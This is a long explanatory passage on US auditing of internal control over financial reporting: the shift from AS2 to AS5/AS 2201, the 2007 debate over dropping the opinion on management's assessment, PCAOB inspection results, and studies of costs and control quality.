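AS 2201 does not allow an auditor who does all this to ignore management's assessment. The auditor must use the same control framework as management and, as under AS2, obtain a signed letter in which management confirms that it evaluated the controls without relying on the auditor's tests and has disclosed every deficiency it found. If management refuses to sign, the auditor must withdraw or disclaim an opinion.

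Managers who made no assessment cannot honestly sign the letter, so the auditor still cannot give an opinion on the company's controls. AS 2201 has no counterpart to AS2's eight elements of an adequate process, however, so managers who made only a cursory assessment can now sign. The auditor may have no reason to object unless such poor monitoring is itself a weakness in the controls.

The auditor also checks management's published report. As under AS2, the auditor must describe in its own report any material weakness that management left out. If management mentions a weakness but describes it misleadingly, the auditor has to say so and supply what is missing. Readers therefore get the correction even though the auditor gives no separate opinion on management's assessment.

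The auditor can also use tests by internal auditors, other employees, or outsiders working for management or the audit committee. AS2 required the auditor's own work to provide the principal evidence for the opinion, but AS 2201 has no such overall rule. How much the auditor can use others' tests depends on the risk of the control and on the testers' competence and objectivity. High competence does not make up for low objectivity, or the reverse. At the pump company, the auditor might accept the internal auditors' tests of credit approvals but would want to test the invoice matching independently because of the bonuses. Because the walkthrough takes a good deal of judgment, the auditor should perform it or supervise the people who do.

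The newer rule makes better use of effort, since retesting a low-risk control adds little. But it sets no minimum for how much of the evidence the auditor must gather first-hand, so it does not rule out the over-reliance that bank regulators saw under FDICIA.

### Where the method is weak

The opinion on ICFR covers a single day. Suppose the pump company had replaced the clerk's check in October with software that blocks an invoice from posting until the carrier confirms delivery. Once the auditor had tested the software, the old check would not affect the opinion. The company could get an unqualified opinion even though its revenue figures for the first three quarters of that year came from a process that did not work.

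Auditors also cannot do all their testing on December 31. They test many controls earlier and then ask whether anything has changed, which under AS 2201 might be enough if the risk is low. They usually have to test controls over closing the books after year-end, because that is when the company closes them. But a test done after year-end may not show how a control worked at year-end. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) describes a financial company that used passwords stored on mobile devices to access its customers' assets. KPMG tested the company's use of the devices to approve transactions, but only after year-end, and did nothing to establish that the control had been the same on the last day of the year.

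A random sample can also miss failures that are concentrated in a few weeks of the year. Suppose the last weeks of the four quarters account for a tenth of the pump company's invoices, and a third of those fail while none of the others do. One invoice in thirty then fails over the whole year. A random sample of 25 would contain no failures with probability (29/30)^25, or about 43%, so the auditor in the example was lucky to find two. A sample of 15 taken only from quarter-ends would miss the problem about 0.2% of the time. Knowing where to look matters far more here than sample size, and the auditor learned where to look from the bonus scheme and a clerk's casual remark.

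Controls that run less often leave less to sample. If a supervisor skips three of twelve monthly bank reconciliations and the auditor tests three months at random, the chance of missing every skipped month is 38%. Automated controls are easier to test because software does the same thing each time unless somebody changes it, but the auditor also has to test the company's control over those changes. At one industrial company, KPMG had not properly tested that control, so the PCAOB concluded that KPMG's test of an automated purchasing control was insufficient.

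The hardest controls to test are those that depend on someone's judgment. When the controller signs the monthly comparison with the budget, her signature does not show which differences she questioned or whether she believed the answers. The auditor has to find out what she did and whether the figures she reviewed were complete, since even a careful review is of little use if the report is wrong. KPMG's auditors did not do this adequately on several occasions. At a health care company, they tested a review of inventory costs without evaluating how the reviewers checked that the cost data were accurate and complete. At the industrial company, they did not evaluate how a reviewer investigated differences between capital spending and the budget, a review almost identical to the controller's at the pump company.

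### What inspectors have found

The PCAOB inspects audit firms by reviewing parts of selected audits. It chooses most of these audits based on risk, so the results do not represent all audits. Part I.A of each inspection report covers audits in which the firm signed its opinion on the accounts, on ICFR or on both without enough evidence to support it.

Inspectors reviewed 780 audits at 143 firms in 2025 and put 23% of them in this category, down from 38% in 2024 (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). The rate at the Big Four, the largest US firms, fell from 20% to 8%. The rates at the next two firms were much higher, at 34% for BDO USA and 33% for Grant Thornton, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*.

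These rates do not separate the audit of controls from the audit of the accounts. The PCAOB's reports on individual firms show the difference better, because they count how often inspectors cited each standard in Part I.A. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes a basic failure in auditing controls, in which Deloitte tested no controls over the prices that a consumer goods company used to record some of its revenue. The table also draws on the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) and *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026).

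| Firm | Audits reviewed, 2025 | Of these, audits that included ICFR | Audits in Part I.A, 2025 | AS 2201 citations, 2023 | AS 2201 citations, 2024 | AS 2201 citations, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 64 | 57 | 3 | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| EY | 64 | 59 | 3 | 49 | 54 | 4 |
| KPMG | 64 | 56 | 8 | 36 | 30 | 15 |
| PwC | 64 | 55 | 6 | 13 | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 256 | 227 | 20 | 111 | 105 | 27 |

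AS 2201 accounts for 27 of the 47 citations in the four reports for 2025, though several citations can come from the same audit. Seven of KPMG's eight audits in Part I.A had a deficiency in the ICFR work, and in three of those seven it was the only problem. In six of 61 audits, KPMG also told audit committees that it had found no significant deficiencies, or no deficiencies at all. AS 2201 forbids such reports because the audit is not designed to find every deficiency less severe than a material weakness.

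The fall from 105 citations to 27 in one year is surprisingly steep. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) reasonably argues that improvement should have slowed as the rate approached zero, but it sped up. The PCAOB warns against comparing years because it inspects different audits, and different parts of them, each year. But it picked almost the same number of audits from these four firms in both years, with the same split between risk-based and random choices, so a change in selection probably explains little of the fall. The more likely explanations are better auditing, less demanding inspection, or both. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said its staff were still working out the cause.

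An auditor can reach the right opinion even in an audit listed in Part I.A. After the 2023 inspections, EY changed two of its ICFR opinions to adverse and PwC changed one, out of 203 audits at the four firms that included ICFR. The reports list no such change from the 2025 inspections. There were probably more wrong opinions than these numbers show, because inspectors have no direct access to managers or the books. They see only the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures, and the PCAOB acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a material weakness exists. Its inspectors check the auditor's process, much as many companies in 2003 wanted auditors to check only management's process.

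## Why regulators moved to one direct opinion, and who objected

In December 2006 US regulators proposed two changes to the audit of ICFR. Auditors would stop giving an opinion on management's assessment, leaving only the direct opinion on the controls, and would stop evaluating the process behind the assessment. These changes need separate defences, though people often treated them as one in the debate that followed. Dropping the opinion saved no testing, because both opinions required the same work under AS2, but auditors did have less to do once they no longer had to evaluate management's process.

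### The proposals and the final rules

On December 5, the PCAOB's *Board to Consider Proposing a Revised Auditing Standard on Internal Control* (2006) announced that the new standard would make clear that the audit did not include an opinion on the adequacy of management's process. AS2 had never required such an opinion, but many people thought it did. Two weeks later, the PCAOB's *Statement on Proposed New Standard Concerning the Audit of Internal Control* went further and listed the separate evaluation of management's process among the provisions that "drive unneeded work".

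The SEC issued its own proposal the next day, in the Federal Register's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2006). It offered managers guidance on evaluating their controls and rewrote the rule on the auditor's report to call for an opinion on whether the company had maintained effective ICFR, instead of on whether management's assessment was fairly stated.

The SEC argued that a direct opinion would make the auditor's responsibility clearer to readers. It also argued that readers would lose no information, since a direct opinion "necessarily conveys" whether management's assessment is fairly stated. The PCAOB adopted AS5 in May 2007. The SEC amended its rule in June and approved AS5 in July. Companies could file a report in either form until the new standard became compulsory.

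The PCAOB had already written one standard with a single direct opinion, Auditing Standard No. 4 (2005), which the SEC approved in February 2006. It lets a company that has reported and fixed a material weakness have the fix confirmed without waiting for the next annual audit. The engagement is voluntary and can cover several weaknesses at once. As the standard's title, *Reporting on Whether a Previously Reported Material Weakness Continues to Exist*, suggests, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the weakness still exists, not on whether management's claim to have fixed it is fairly stated. The standard is a good precedent for the clarity of a direct opinion but a poor one for its legality, because section 404(b) covers the annual assessment and does not govern a voluntary engagement.

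### AS2 as management's manual

The regulators' other reason concerned the evaluation of management's process. Without guidance of their own, managers had built their evaluations around AS2, and the SEC thought this had probably led companies to test and document too much.

Surveys of larger companies put the early cost of complying with section 404 at between $860,000 and $5.4 million per company. One commenter, the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, estimated that management's own work could account for 70–75% of the total. If that is roughly right, letting managers design a cheaper process could save more than any change to the auditor's report.

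In its guidance, the SEC asked managers to identify the controls that address the risk of a material misstatement and to gather more evidence where the risk is higher. In a low-risk area, a manager's daily contact with a control might provide enough evidence. A company that followed the guidance would satisfy the SEC's rule, but it could use another method.

Several commenters doubted that this would free managers from the auditing standard. According to the SEC's *Memorandum to the File* (2007), representatives of the Institute of Management Accountants told SEC staff in February that managers would still use the new standard as their guide because it was so much more detailed than the SEC's guidance. IDW (2007), the institute of public auditors in Germany, argued that PCAOB inspectors could hold auditors to the detailed requirements and auditors could then press management to meet them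 too, so that the auditors' documentation standard would end up governing management's files.

The Institute of Internal Auditors (2007) thought managers would benefit from testing the same important controls as the auditor, by similar methods, because the auditor could then rely on more of their work and charge less. This is sensible, and the SEC acknowledged that a company that did less work under the new guidance might lose some of its savings if its auditor then used less of that work.

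The PCAOB responded by adopting the SEC's definition of a material weakness and cutting some of the detail from its draft. According to the PCAOB, commenters generally supported ending the evaluation of management's process. That change removed the threat that an auditor would withhold an opinion because management's process did not match AS2's list. But managers still had a financial incentive to copy the auditor, so the regulators were right about this problem but a little optimistic about how far the change would solve it.

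### A split over which opinion to keep

The SEC received over 200 letters on its proposal, of which about 70 discussed the rule amendments. Those who commented on the auditor's opinion preferred one opinion to two, but about half wanted to keep the direct opinion and the rest wanted the auditor to report on management's assessment instead.

Companies and auditors were each divided. Cisco, Procter & Gamble and Eli Lilly supported the direct opinion, as did the accounting firm Grant Thornton. Nike, Nasdaq and the mining company BHP opposed it. The Center for Audit Quality (2007), which represented about 800 US audit firms, supported the PCAOB's draft standard. IDW and the European Federation of Accountants (FEE, 2007) thought the regulators were keeping the wrong opinion.

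The European bodies' position is worth taking seriously, because their members audit companies and would presumably earn more from testing controls than from reviewing somebody else's tests. The Institute of Internal Auditors had the opposite interest, since internal auditors often do management's testing and would matter more if the outside auditor's report depended on that testing.

The Institute of Internal Auditors wanted management to attest to the controls and the external auditor to attest to management's attestation. It called the auditor's own report on the controls a "fundamentally unrealistic and unfair expectation". Managers run the company's operations and are responsible for them. An external auditor does neither, and the institute argued that no auditing technique could make up for that.

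FEE argued that management is responsible for internal control, so the auditor's work should build on management's. Under the proposals, management and the auditor would each examine the same controls, using their own methods and guidance. FEE wanted "one approach", "not two separate exercises". It also thought the PCAOB had contradicted itself by calling the evaluation of management's process unnecessary while still expecting auditors to understand that process. The PCAOB's two positions are compatible, since an auditor can read management's files to learn how the company works without deciding whether management did enough.

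The Institute of Management Accountants (2007) complained that the PCAOB's draft relied on decades-old audit thinking and preserved a "power imbalance for auditors". Its letter mostly addressed how the drafts handled risk, but the SEC listed the institute among those who wanted the auditor to report on management's assessment.

When the SEC asked for comments on the final text of AS5, it received 37 letters, many of them favourable. The SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007) reports that a few commenters still believed the regulators had kept the wrong opinion, among them the Institute of Management Accountants, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, and the Hundred Group of finance directors.

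### What section 404(b) requires

The simplest objection was that the new rule conflicted with the Act. Section 404(b) requires the auditor to attest to "the assessment made by the management", but under the new rule auditors would not give an opinion on that assessment.

IDW made the most careful version of this argument. If "assessment" in section 404(b) meant management's published conclusion, as some people read it, an opinion on that conclusion would already tell investors whether the controls worked, and Congress would have had no reason to demand a separate evaluation of the controls in section 103. IDW inferred that "assessment" must mean the work management did, and that the Act requires an opinion on that work as well as one on the controls. If one opinion had to be dropped, IDW thought the direct opinion had less support in the text.

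There are two problems with this. First, Section 404(a) requires a company's annual report to contain an assessment, and a report can contain a conclusion but not several months of testing. Second, Section 103 requires things that an opinion on management's conclusion would not supply, such as the findings from the auditor's own tests, so it has a purpose even if "assessment" means the conclusion.

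The SEC replied that its rule was consistent with both section 103 and section 404(b). Section 103 requires auditors to test the controls and report what they find, so it is a good argument against having them only review management's work. But it does not explain why auditors may stop giving the opinion that section 404(b) seems to describe. The SEC had to rely on its claim that the direct opinion already conveys whether management is right.

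That claim is nearly always correct, and under AS5 the auditor still comments on management's assessment when it needs correcting. This achieves the purpose of section 404(b). It is more doubtful whether an auditor who says nothing separate about a correct assessment has "reported on" it, and a strict reader could reasonably conclude that the auditor has not.

The SEC's proposed rule still said the auditor must "attest to, and report on, such assessment", and the Institute of Internal Auditors pointed out that these words supported its position. Others, including Microsoft and the accounting firm BDO Seidman, found it confusing to call a direct opinion a report "on management's assessment". The SEC removed the phrases, which made the final rule clearer but took out the words that most closely followed the statute.

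IDW thought the proper solution was to amend the Act. It preferred that management make an assertion about the controls and that the auditor give an opinion on that assertion alone, as auditors do with financial statements. It accepted that the Act did not allow this either.

### Whether checking management's work is enough

The SEC's main practical argument, which the PCAOB had also made in 2004, was that reviewing management's work alone might not give the auditor enough assurance. That is a convincing argument against a review alone, but few of the objectors wanted one. Like some of the companies that had commented on AS2, the objectors accepted some direct testing, though far less than a direct opinion required. They disagreed with the SEC about how much an auditor could safely rely on management's work.

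In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 100 have a material weakness at year-end. Management misses the weakness at 60 of them, so those 60 wrongly report that their controls are effective. If auditors who review management's process catch a quarter of the missed weaknesses, 45 remain undetected. If auditors who test the controls directly catch two thirds, 20 remain. Investors relying on favourable reports would be misled about 45 of 945 companies (4.8%) in the first case and 20 of 920 (2.2%) in the second.

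AS2 required auditors to evaluate management's process and to test controls directly. If the two methods caught weaknesses independently, using both would miss 15 weaknesses per 1,000 companies, and dropping the evaluation would miss five more. Dropping it would miss no more if direct testing would have found everything the evaluation found.

These results depend on the catch rates, which depend on why management missed the weaknesses. Suppose 24 of the 60 involve a risk that never occurred to management, such as an unusual way of recording revenue early. An auditor who works from management's files will not think of it either. This auditor catches a quarter of the other 36, or nine, and leaves 51 undetected. An auditor who follows transactions through the company has some chance of noticing the risk, so direct testing might still leave only 20 undetected. But if an auditor doing direct testing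 picks controls from management's list of risks, all 24 stay hidden, and catching two thirds of the rest leaves 36 undetected.

The Institute of Management Accountants gave several examples of how management itself can be the risk: chief executives who gain financially from falsifying results, managers who override controls, and senior staff who order improper entries after the books have closed. It used these examples to criticise the regulators' approach to risk, but they also count against the opinion it preferred, because managers who are falsifying the accounts are unlikely to identify themselves as a risk in the file they give the auditor.

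Direct testing could also make management less careful. A manager who knows the auditor will test the important controls anyway, and will not judge management's process, has less reason to do a thorough job. Consumer groups had a related worry that managers would use the SEC's guidance to defend deficient evaluations, and another commenter, Tatum, feared a "minimalist" attitude. The SEC answered that it would still require a sufficient evaluation and would judge each case on its facts. But it could not look at every company every year, as auditors had done under AS2.

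In the example, direct testing still leaves fewer weaknesses than the process review when management is less careful, as long as the auditor's catch rate stays the same. If management misses 90 weaknesses instead of 60, direct testing leaves 30, compared with 45 under the process review. Even if management found nothing, direct testing would leave only about 33. But if the auditor's work also suffers because the files are poor and there are no useful tests to rely on, the auditor might catch only half of the 90, which leaves 45, the same as the process review.

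| Invented assumption | Weaknesses left after a review of management's process | Weaknesses left after direct testing |
|---|---|---|
| Management misses 60; the auditor catches a quarter by review or two thirds by direct testing | 45 | 20 |
| Only the reviewer shares management's blind spots on 24 weaknesses | 51 | 20 |
| The reviewer and the direct tester both share them | 51 | 36 |
| Direct testing makes management careless, so it misses 90 | 45 | 30 |
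| The same, and the direct tester now catches only half | 45 | 45 |

The table favors direct testing because it holds the number of broken controls constant. Managers who look for problems during the year can fix some of them before December 31. If they stopped looking, more than 100 companies might have a material weakness at year-end, and investors would be worse off even if auditors reported most of those weaknesses.

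The objectors' best argument is that the same effect might work in reverse, with a process review making managers so careful that the auditor would have much less to catch. But to match the 20 that direct testing leaves, the prospect of a review would have to reduce management's misses from 60 to about 27. That is a lot to expect, particularly when some of the misses come from risks that management has not thought of or does not want anyone to find.

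The SEC's reply is therefore a sound argument against auditing only management's process. It is a weaker argument against what the objectors actually proposed, a review plus a small amount of direct testing, because a few well-chosen tests might find most of what a larger number would. The PCAOB came closer to answering that proposal in 2007, when it told the SEC's commissioners that the audit need not be confined to the procedures management had already performed. The auditor's ability to look beyond those procedures is the important point.

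### Duplicated testing and cost

Companies such as Hess and Nike argued that a direct opinion would make auditors repeat tests that management had already done, and that the companies would pay for both. In its 2007 order, the SEC argued instead that an opinion on management's process could discourage managers from using their own judgment and could raise audit costs without enough benefit to justify them. Each side thought the opinion it opposed would cost more, but neither had figures that separated the costs of the two.

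The SEC's cost-benefit analysis could not settle this because it covered the guidance for management and explicitly excluded the costs of the auditing standard. Suppose that in the invented example direct testing costs $400,000 more per company than a process review. Across 1,000 companies, that is $400 million to find 25 more material weaknesses, or $16 million each. The extra spending might be worthwhile if one of those weaknesses would have led to another Enron, but not if most would never have produced a material error.

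AS5 addressed the companies' objection to duplication better than the SEC's order did. It let auditors vary their testing with risk and use more of other people's tests, which removed much of the duplication for low-risk controls. For high-risk controls, some duplication is useful because an independent test can show that management's test was wrong.

FEE and IDW warned that the savings would be smaller than the regulators expected. Management's evaluation is one of the company's controls, so auditors would still examine it even if they gave no opinion on it. FEE added that auditors pay more attention to inspectors than to the wording of standards. The PCAOB criticised firms in its inspection reports for doing too little, and AS5 did not prohibit excessive work, so a nervous auditor might not cut back. FEE suggested a field test of the expected savings. The regulators went ahead without one,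 though the SEC told its staff to examine whether PCAOB inspections were encouraging auditors to work more efficiently.

### Who makes the statement

The Institute of Internal Auditors also objected on principle. It wrote that the job of auditing is "to give an opinion on management's statement not to create a ...". In an audit of a company's accounts, management writes the accounts and the auditor comments on them. But an auditor's statement that a company maintained effective ICFR would make sense even if management had published nothing.

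In that sense the institute was right that an auditor who gives a direct opinion makes their own statement about the controls. But auditors had been giving direct opinions since AS2 took effect in 2004, and the 2007 rule only removed the separate opinion on management's assessment. Section 404(a) still requires management to report its own assessment.

Management's statement also has its own legal consequences, as the SEC's treatment of smaller companies shows. The SEC planned to have these companies publish a management report for one year before they needed an auditor's report. To protect managers from being second-guessed in the meantime, it treated the first report as "furnished" rather than "filed". Unless the company chose otherwise, the report was therefore not subject to section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act, which makes people liable for misleading statements in filed documents.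 Managers would not have needed this protection if responsibility for the conclusion had passed to the auditor.

Auditors had to follow stricter and more detailed requirements than managers did. IDW was concerned that if managers could reach a conclusion on less evidence, readers might infer that the auditor was taking more responsibility for the controls than the people who ran them. The PCAOB answered that managers and auditors need different evidence. Managers work with the controls every day and can rely to some extent on self-assessment, while an auditor visits occasionally and has to inspect documents and ask questions to learn what managers may already know.

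This explains why managers may need fewer formal tests. It does not fully answer IDW's concern, because investors cannot see what managers know from daily experience and will probably trust the report based on more testing. The likely drawback of a direct opinion is that people give less attention to management's statement, even though management's legal duties stay the same.

The auditor's legal exposure probably depends less on the choice of opinion than the argument about authorship suggests. The Institute of Management Accountants warned of "potentially crippling litigation risk" for audit firms, but it blamed the regulators' approach to risk, not the direct opinion. If a company reports that its controls are effective when it has a material weakness, an auditor who wrote that management's assessment was fairly stated would be wrong, and so would one who wrote that the controls were effective.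 Shareholders who lost money could make much the same complaint against either. An auditor could reduce the exposure by promising less, for example only that management had followed a reasonable process, but management can do that and still have controls that do not work.

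## How often the two opinions differed, and what changed after 2007

From late 2004 to 2007, auditors signed several thousand reports a year that contained both opinions. Those reports offer a test of the SEC's claim that readers can already learn from a direct opinion on the controls whether management's assessment is right. The effects of dropping the opinion on management's assessment are harder to determine because so much else changed at the same time.

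### Disagreements in the two-opinion years

Whenever management admitted that its controls were ineffective, AS2 called for a favourable opinion on management's assessment and an adverse one on the controls, so this combination did not mean that the auditor disagreed with management. A disagreement would normally appear as an adverse opinion on the assessment.

The main tallies from those years do not list such opinions separately, but a rough estimate is possible. Nearly all disagreements should have been cases where management reported "effective" and the auditor found a material weakness. Each of these adds one to the number of adverse direct opinions and nothing to the number of managements reporting "not effective", so if there had been many, the auditors' total would have been well above management's.

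Scarborough and Taylor, an SEC accountant and an accounting professor, counted management's reports. Cheffers and Whalen (2007) counted auditors' adverse opinions for the data company Audit Analytics in *Second Year 404 Dashboard*. *Materially Weak* (2007), a report by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises shareholders, also counted auditors' adverse opinions. The first year in the table covers fiscal years ending between mid-November 2004 and mid-November 2005.

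| Who judged the controls ineffective | Counted by | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Scarborough and Taylor | 598 (15.7%) | 402 (10.3%) |
| The auditor | Cheffers and Whalen | 623 (16.9%) | 401 (10.5%) |
| The auditor | Glass Lewis | 588 (16.0%) | 403 (10.9%) |

In the first year, the two totals for auditors differ by 35, although they are meant to count the same thing, and management's total falls between them. In the second year, all three totals are almost identical, though Cheffers and Whalen's includes 11 adverse opinions that they expected from companies filing late. The compilers used slightly different sets of companies, so there could have been a couple of dozen disagreements between management and auditors in the first year that the totals don't show. Even 25 would be less than 1% of the 3,801 management reports that Scarborough and Taylor counted.

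A reader who saw only the direct opinion and assumed that management had reached the same conclusion would therefore have been right about nearly every company. The figures also imply that close to 600 companies in the first year received a favourable opinion on management's assessment and an adverse opinion on their controls. CFO magazine reported that Computer Sciences Corporation called the opinion on management's assertion "redundant", and the counts support that view.

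They do not show that management would have reached the right conclusion without an auditor. Glass Lewis looked at companies that disclosed material weaknesses immediately after section 404 took effect. About 95% of them had told investors that their controls were effective up to the last quarter before the audit. Glass Lewis concluded that managers had either lied or been unaware of the weaknesses. Some managers had probably found the problems themselves, since they were also doing their first full annual evaluation, but this is unlikely to explain most of the change.

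Managers could also change their conclusion after the auditor told them what it had found. The threat of an adverse opinion on their assessment may have encouraged this, but an adverse opinion on the controls themselves would have been just as embarrassing.

### When auditors gave no opinion

Glass Lewis counted 20 disclaimers and 420 adverse opinions for fiscal 2004, and 12 disclaimers and 464 adverse opinions for fiscal 2005. It explained that some companies were not ready for a first audit, for example because management had not finished its evaluation. Scarborough and Taylor found only ten companies in the first year and seven in the second that cited a disclaimer or another limit on scope. Their count is probably lower because it covers only companies whose management reported ineffective controls, which leaves out any company that published no assessment.

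Compliance Week quoted several of these reports in 2005. RAE Systems had not finished documenting and testing a significant portion of its controls, so BDO Seidman withheld both opinions. Grant Thornton did the same at Pre-Paid Legal Services, where management had not completed its assessment. At Southern Union and Shurgard Storage Centers, management had published no assessment, so PwC had none to give an opinion on and disclaimed only an opinion on the controls.

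These disclaimers gave investors information about management's process that an ordinary pair of opinions did not. But as the two PwC reports show, a disclaimer of the direct opinion could give the same information, and it still would today if a company made no assessment. The 2007 change could therefore have hidden only the cases where management did some work but too little to satisfy AS2. There were at most 20 of these in fiscal 2004 and 12 in fiscal 2005, and probably fewer, since some of the companies had no assessment.

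Investors cared about disclaimers. Joseph Halpern, an analyst who followed the computer maker Cray, told Compliance Week that a disclaimer "calls into question the quality of earnings". Nasdaq threatened to delist Cray and several other companies over their disclaimers, then decided that a disclaimer did not break its rules.

Jonas (2006), a managing director at the credit rating agency Moody's, told the SEC that Moody's separated weaknesses confined to particular accounts from those that affected the whole company, such as incompetent accounting staff. In the first year, Moody's took negative action on roughly 20% of the companies that reported control problems, but on the vast majority of those that could not complete their control reports and accounts on time. It could do this without an opinion on whether management's assessment was fairly stated.

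In the second year, 74 companies that Moody's rated reported material weaknesses, and all but four had already had a restatement, a material audit adjustment or a fraud. Jonas complained that managers and auditors seemed to be inferring bad controls from errors that had already been found. His complaint applies equally to the direct opinion, which regulators kept. A direct opinion reached that way is clear but gives investors little warning.

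### Costs and fees under AS5

The most detailed cost figures come from economists at the SEC (2009), who surveyed finance executives in December 2008 and January 2009. About 35% of the companies responded, compared with around 5% in most earlier surveys on section 404. The figures below cover companies that needed an auditor's report, in the year before the 2007 changes and the year after.

| Cost per company | Mean before | Mean after | Median before | Median after |
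|---|---|---|---|---|
| All section 404 costs | $2.87 million | $2.33 million | $1.19 million | $1.04 million |
| Audit fee for the ICFR work | $821,000 | $652,000 | $358,000 | $311,000 |
| Consultants and other vendors | $438,000 | $311,000 | $100,000 | $90,000 |

The average total fell by 19% and the average fee for auditing controls by 21%. Both medians fell by only 13%, which suggests that some of the largest savings went to companies with very high costs. Auditors told the SEC's staff that they do not usually split their bill between the controls and the accounts, so many executives were probably estimating the fee for auditing controls.

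Costs might have fallen without the reforms, because companies get better at this work with practice. The economists therefore compared companies with the same amount of experience. Companies in their second year of control audits reported significantly lower costs after the reforms than second-year companies had before them. Average costs for first-year companies showed no statistically significant fall. Practice alone does not seem to explain the savings, though the two second-year groups contained different companies.

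Of the 1,983 executives who answered, 63% thought AS5 had shortened the audit of ICFR, 25% saw no effect and 11% thought it had made the audit longer. At the largest companies, 67% said AS5 had lowered their total costs, and 45% said the SEC's guidance for managers had done so. The questions covered AS5 as a whole, so the answers can't separate the effect of dropping the opinion on management's assessment from the effect of other changes, such as auditors no longer testing minor items like petty cash.

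The survey also suggests a different explanation for the lower fees. Before the reforms, half of the executives said they had designed their company's evaluation "a great deal" around letting the auditor rely on it. Afterwards, 60% did. The Institute of Management Accountants had predicted something like this when it doubted that managers would stop following the auditor's standard. With more evaluations designed this way, auditors could reuse more of management's tests, which would reduce fees whatever opinion they gave.

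Doogar, Sivadasan and Solomon (2010), in *The Regulation of Public Company Auditing*, studied how audit fees varied with a client's risk of fraud. Fees did not rise with fraud risk under AS2, but they did under AS5. Fees under AS5 were lower on average than they would have been under AS2, but higher for clients with a high risk of fraud.

AS5's instruction to put more effort where the risk is higher explains that pattern much better than the dropped opinion does. Both opinions were based on the same tests, so removing one should have saved every client a similar, small amount, and it gave auditors no reason to charge risky clients more. Ending the evaluation of management's process may have contributed to the lower average.

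### Whether controls got worse

Lower fees are a benefit only if controls did not get worse, and Schroeder and Shepardson (2016), in *Do SOX 404 Control Audits and Management Assessments Improve Overall Internal Control System Quality*, found reason to worry that they did. They judged controls by the quality of companies' later quarterly accruals, which are amounts a company records before the cash moves, such as an allowance for customers who will not pay. Outside auditors do not audit quarterly accounts, so an error there is more likely to reflect the company's own controls than an error in the annual accounts, which the auditor may have corrected.

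By this measure, control audits improved companies' controls at first. After the 2007 change, controls deteriorated at companies with a control audit relative to companies without one. This is the most direct evidence that AS5 might have harmed investors. It is consistent with the fear that managers would relax once auditors stopped judging their process, but equally consistent with auditors testing too little.

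Smaller companies, which did not need a control audit, had to start assessing their own controls for fiscal years ending on or after December 15, 2007, so the gap could have narrowed because their controls improved. This probably explains little of the result, because Schroeder and Shepardson found only limited evidence that management's assessments affect the quality of controls. Accruals are also an indirect measure of that quality, since they can become less accurate when a business becomes less predictable, as many did in 2008.

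The rate of adverse opinions is a poor guide to AS5's effect. It had fallen from 16.9% to 10.5% by the second year of audits, and Cheffers and Whalen put it at 5.4% in early 2007, before AS5 was final. That figure covered only about two thirds of the year's filers, and Cheffers and Whalen expected it to rise by a couple of percentage points as troubled companies filed late. Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* shows that the rate reached its lowest point in 2010 and was back up to 5.3% in 2015. Auditors gave a single direct opinion throughout those years, so the form of the opinion cannot explain the rise.

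The number of adverse opinions could have fallen because controls improved or because auditors missed more material weaknesses. DeFond and Lennox, in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits*, point out that the decline coincided with the PCAOB's concern in 2009 that firms were applying AS5 improperly. If the PCAOB was right, some companies with clean opinions in those years had material weaknesses their auditors should have found.

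### Separating the dropped opinion from everything else

AS5 dropped the opinion and the evaluation of management's process. It also changed the auditor's focus on risk, the use of other people's tests and the definition of a material weakness. The SEC issued its guidance for managers the same summer. A comparison of 2006 with 2008 therefore measures the combined effect of these changes.

It also measures some unrelated events. Johnson, Reichelt and Soileau (2020) note that the PCAOB inspected audit firms more strictly at the same time, which encouraged the firms to improve their audits and reduce their fees. The recession then put further pressure on fees.

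Comparing companies that needed a control audit with those that did not should separate the effect of AS5 from that of the recession, which affected both groups, but their fees were already moving differently before AS5. According to Glass Lewis, audit fees at companies with control audits rose by 66% in 2004 and stayed flat in 2005, while fees at the other companies rose by 23% and then 15%. The comparison would therefore show a relative fall in fees in 2005, two years before AS5. Even a perfect comparison could not separate the effect of the new form of opinion from that of the rest of AS5, because no auditor adopted that form while keeping the rest of AS2.

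The few months in 2007 when companies could file either form of report are the closest thing to a natural experiment. It is a weak one because the companies that switched early chose to, and their auditors would have adopted the rest of AS5 too.

A proper experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give investors identical facts about a company with ineffective controls, show half of them both opinions and the other half only the direct opinion, and ask how much they trust the accounts. They could also give auditors the same client file, vary the opinion required, and compare the hours each auditor plans to spend. No published experiment seems to have done either.

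The SEC's staff interviewed 30 professional users of company accounts, including 15 securities analysts and eight investors. These users generally said that they used control reports the same way after 2007 as before, and that they spent very little time on a report when the controls were effective. Most also found it hard to separate the effect of management's report from that of the auditor's. People who read the reports this way are unlikely to have missed the auditor's opinion on management's assessment. But the interviews covered the uses, benefits and costs of the reports in general, not the form of the opinion, and the 30 were professionals who mostly followed large companies. A private shareholder might have found two opposite-sounding opinions more confusing than they did.

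There is little evidence about auditors' effort beyond Ray's impression that a misunderstanding of the first opinion was causing unnecessary work. If he was right, removing that opinion could have saved some hours, but the fee data cannot show how many.

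## How other audits choose between the company's statement and the facts

Other auditing systems faced the same choice as US regulators did in 2007, and some decided differently. Japan, for example, kept the auditor's opinion on management's assessment, which the United States dropped.

### Who measures first

Accountants also check things other than ICFR and company accounts, such as a factory's carbon emissions. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC, 2020) publishes the British version of ISAE 3000, the international standard for this work. The standard covers attestation engagements, in which someone other than the practitioner measures the matter against set criteria, and direct engagements, in which the practitioner does. ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, likewise defines the difference by who measures first.

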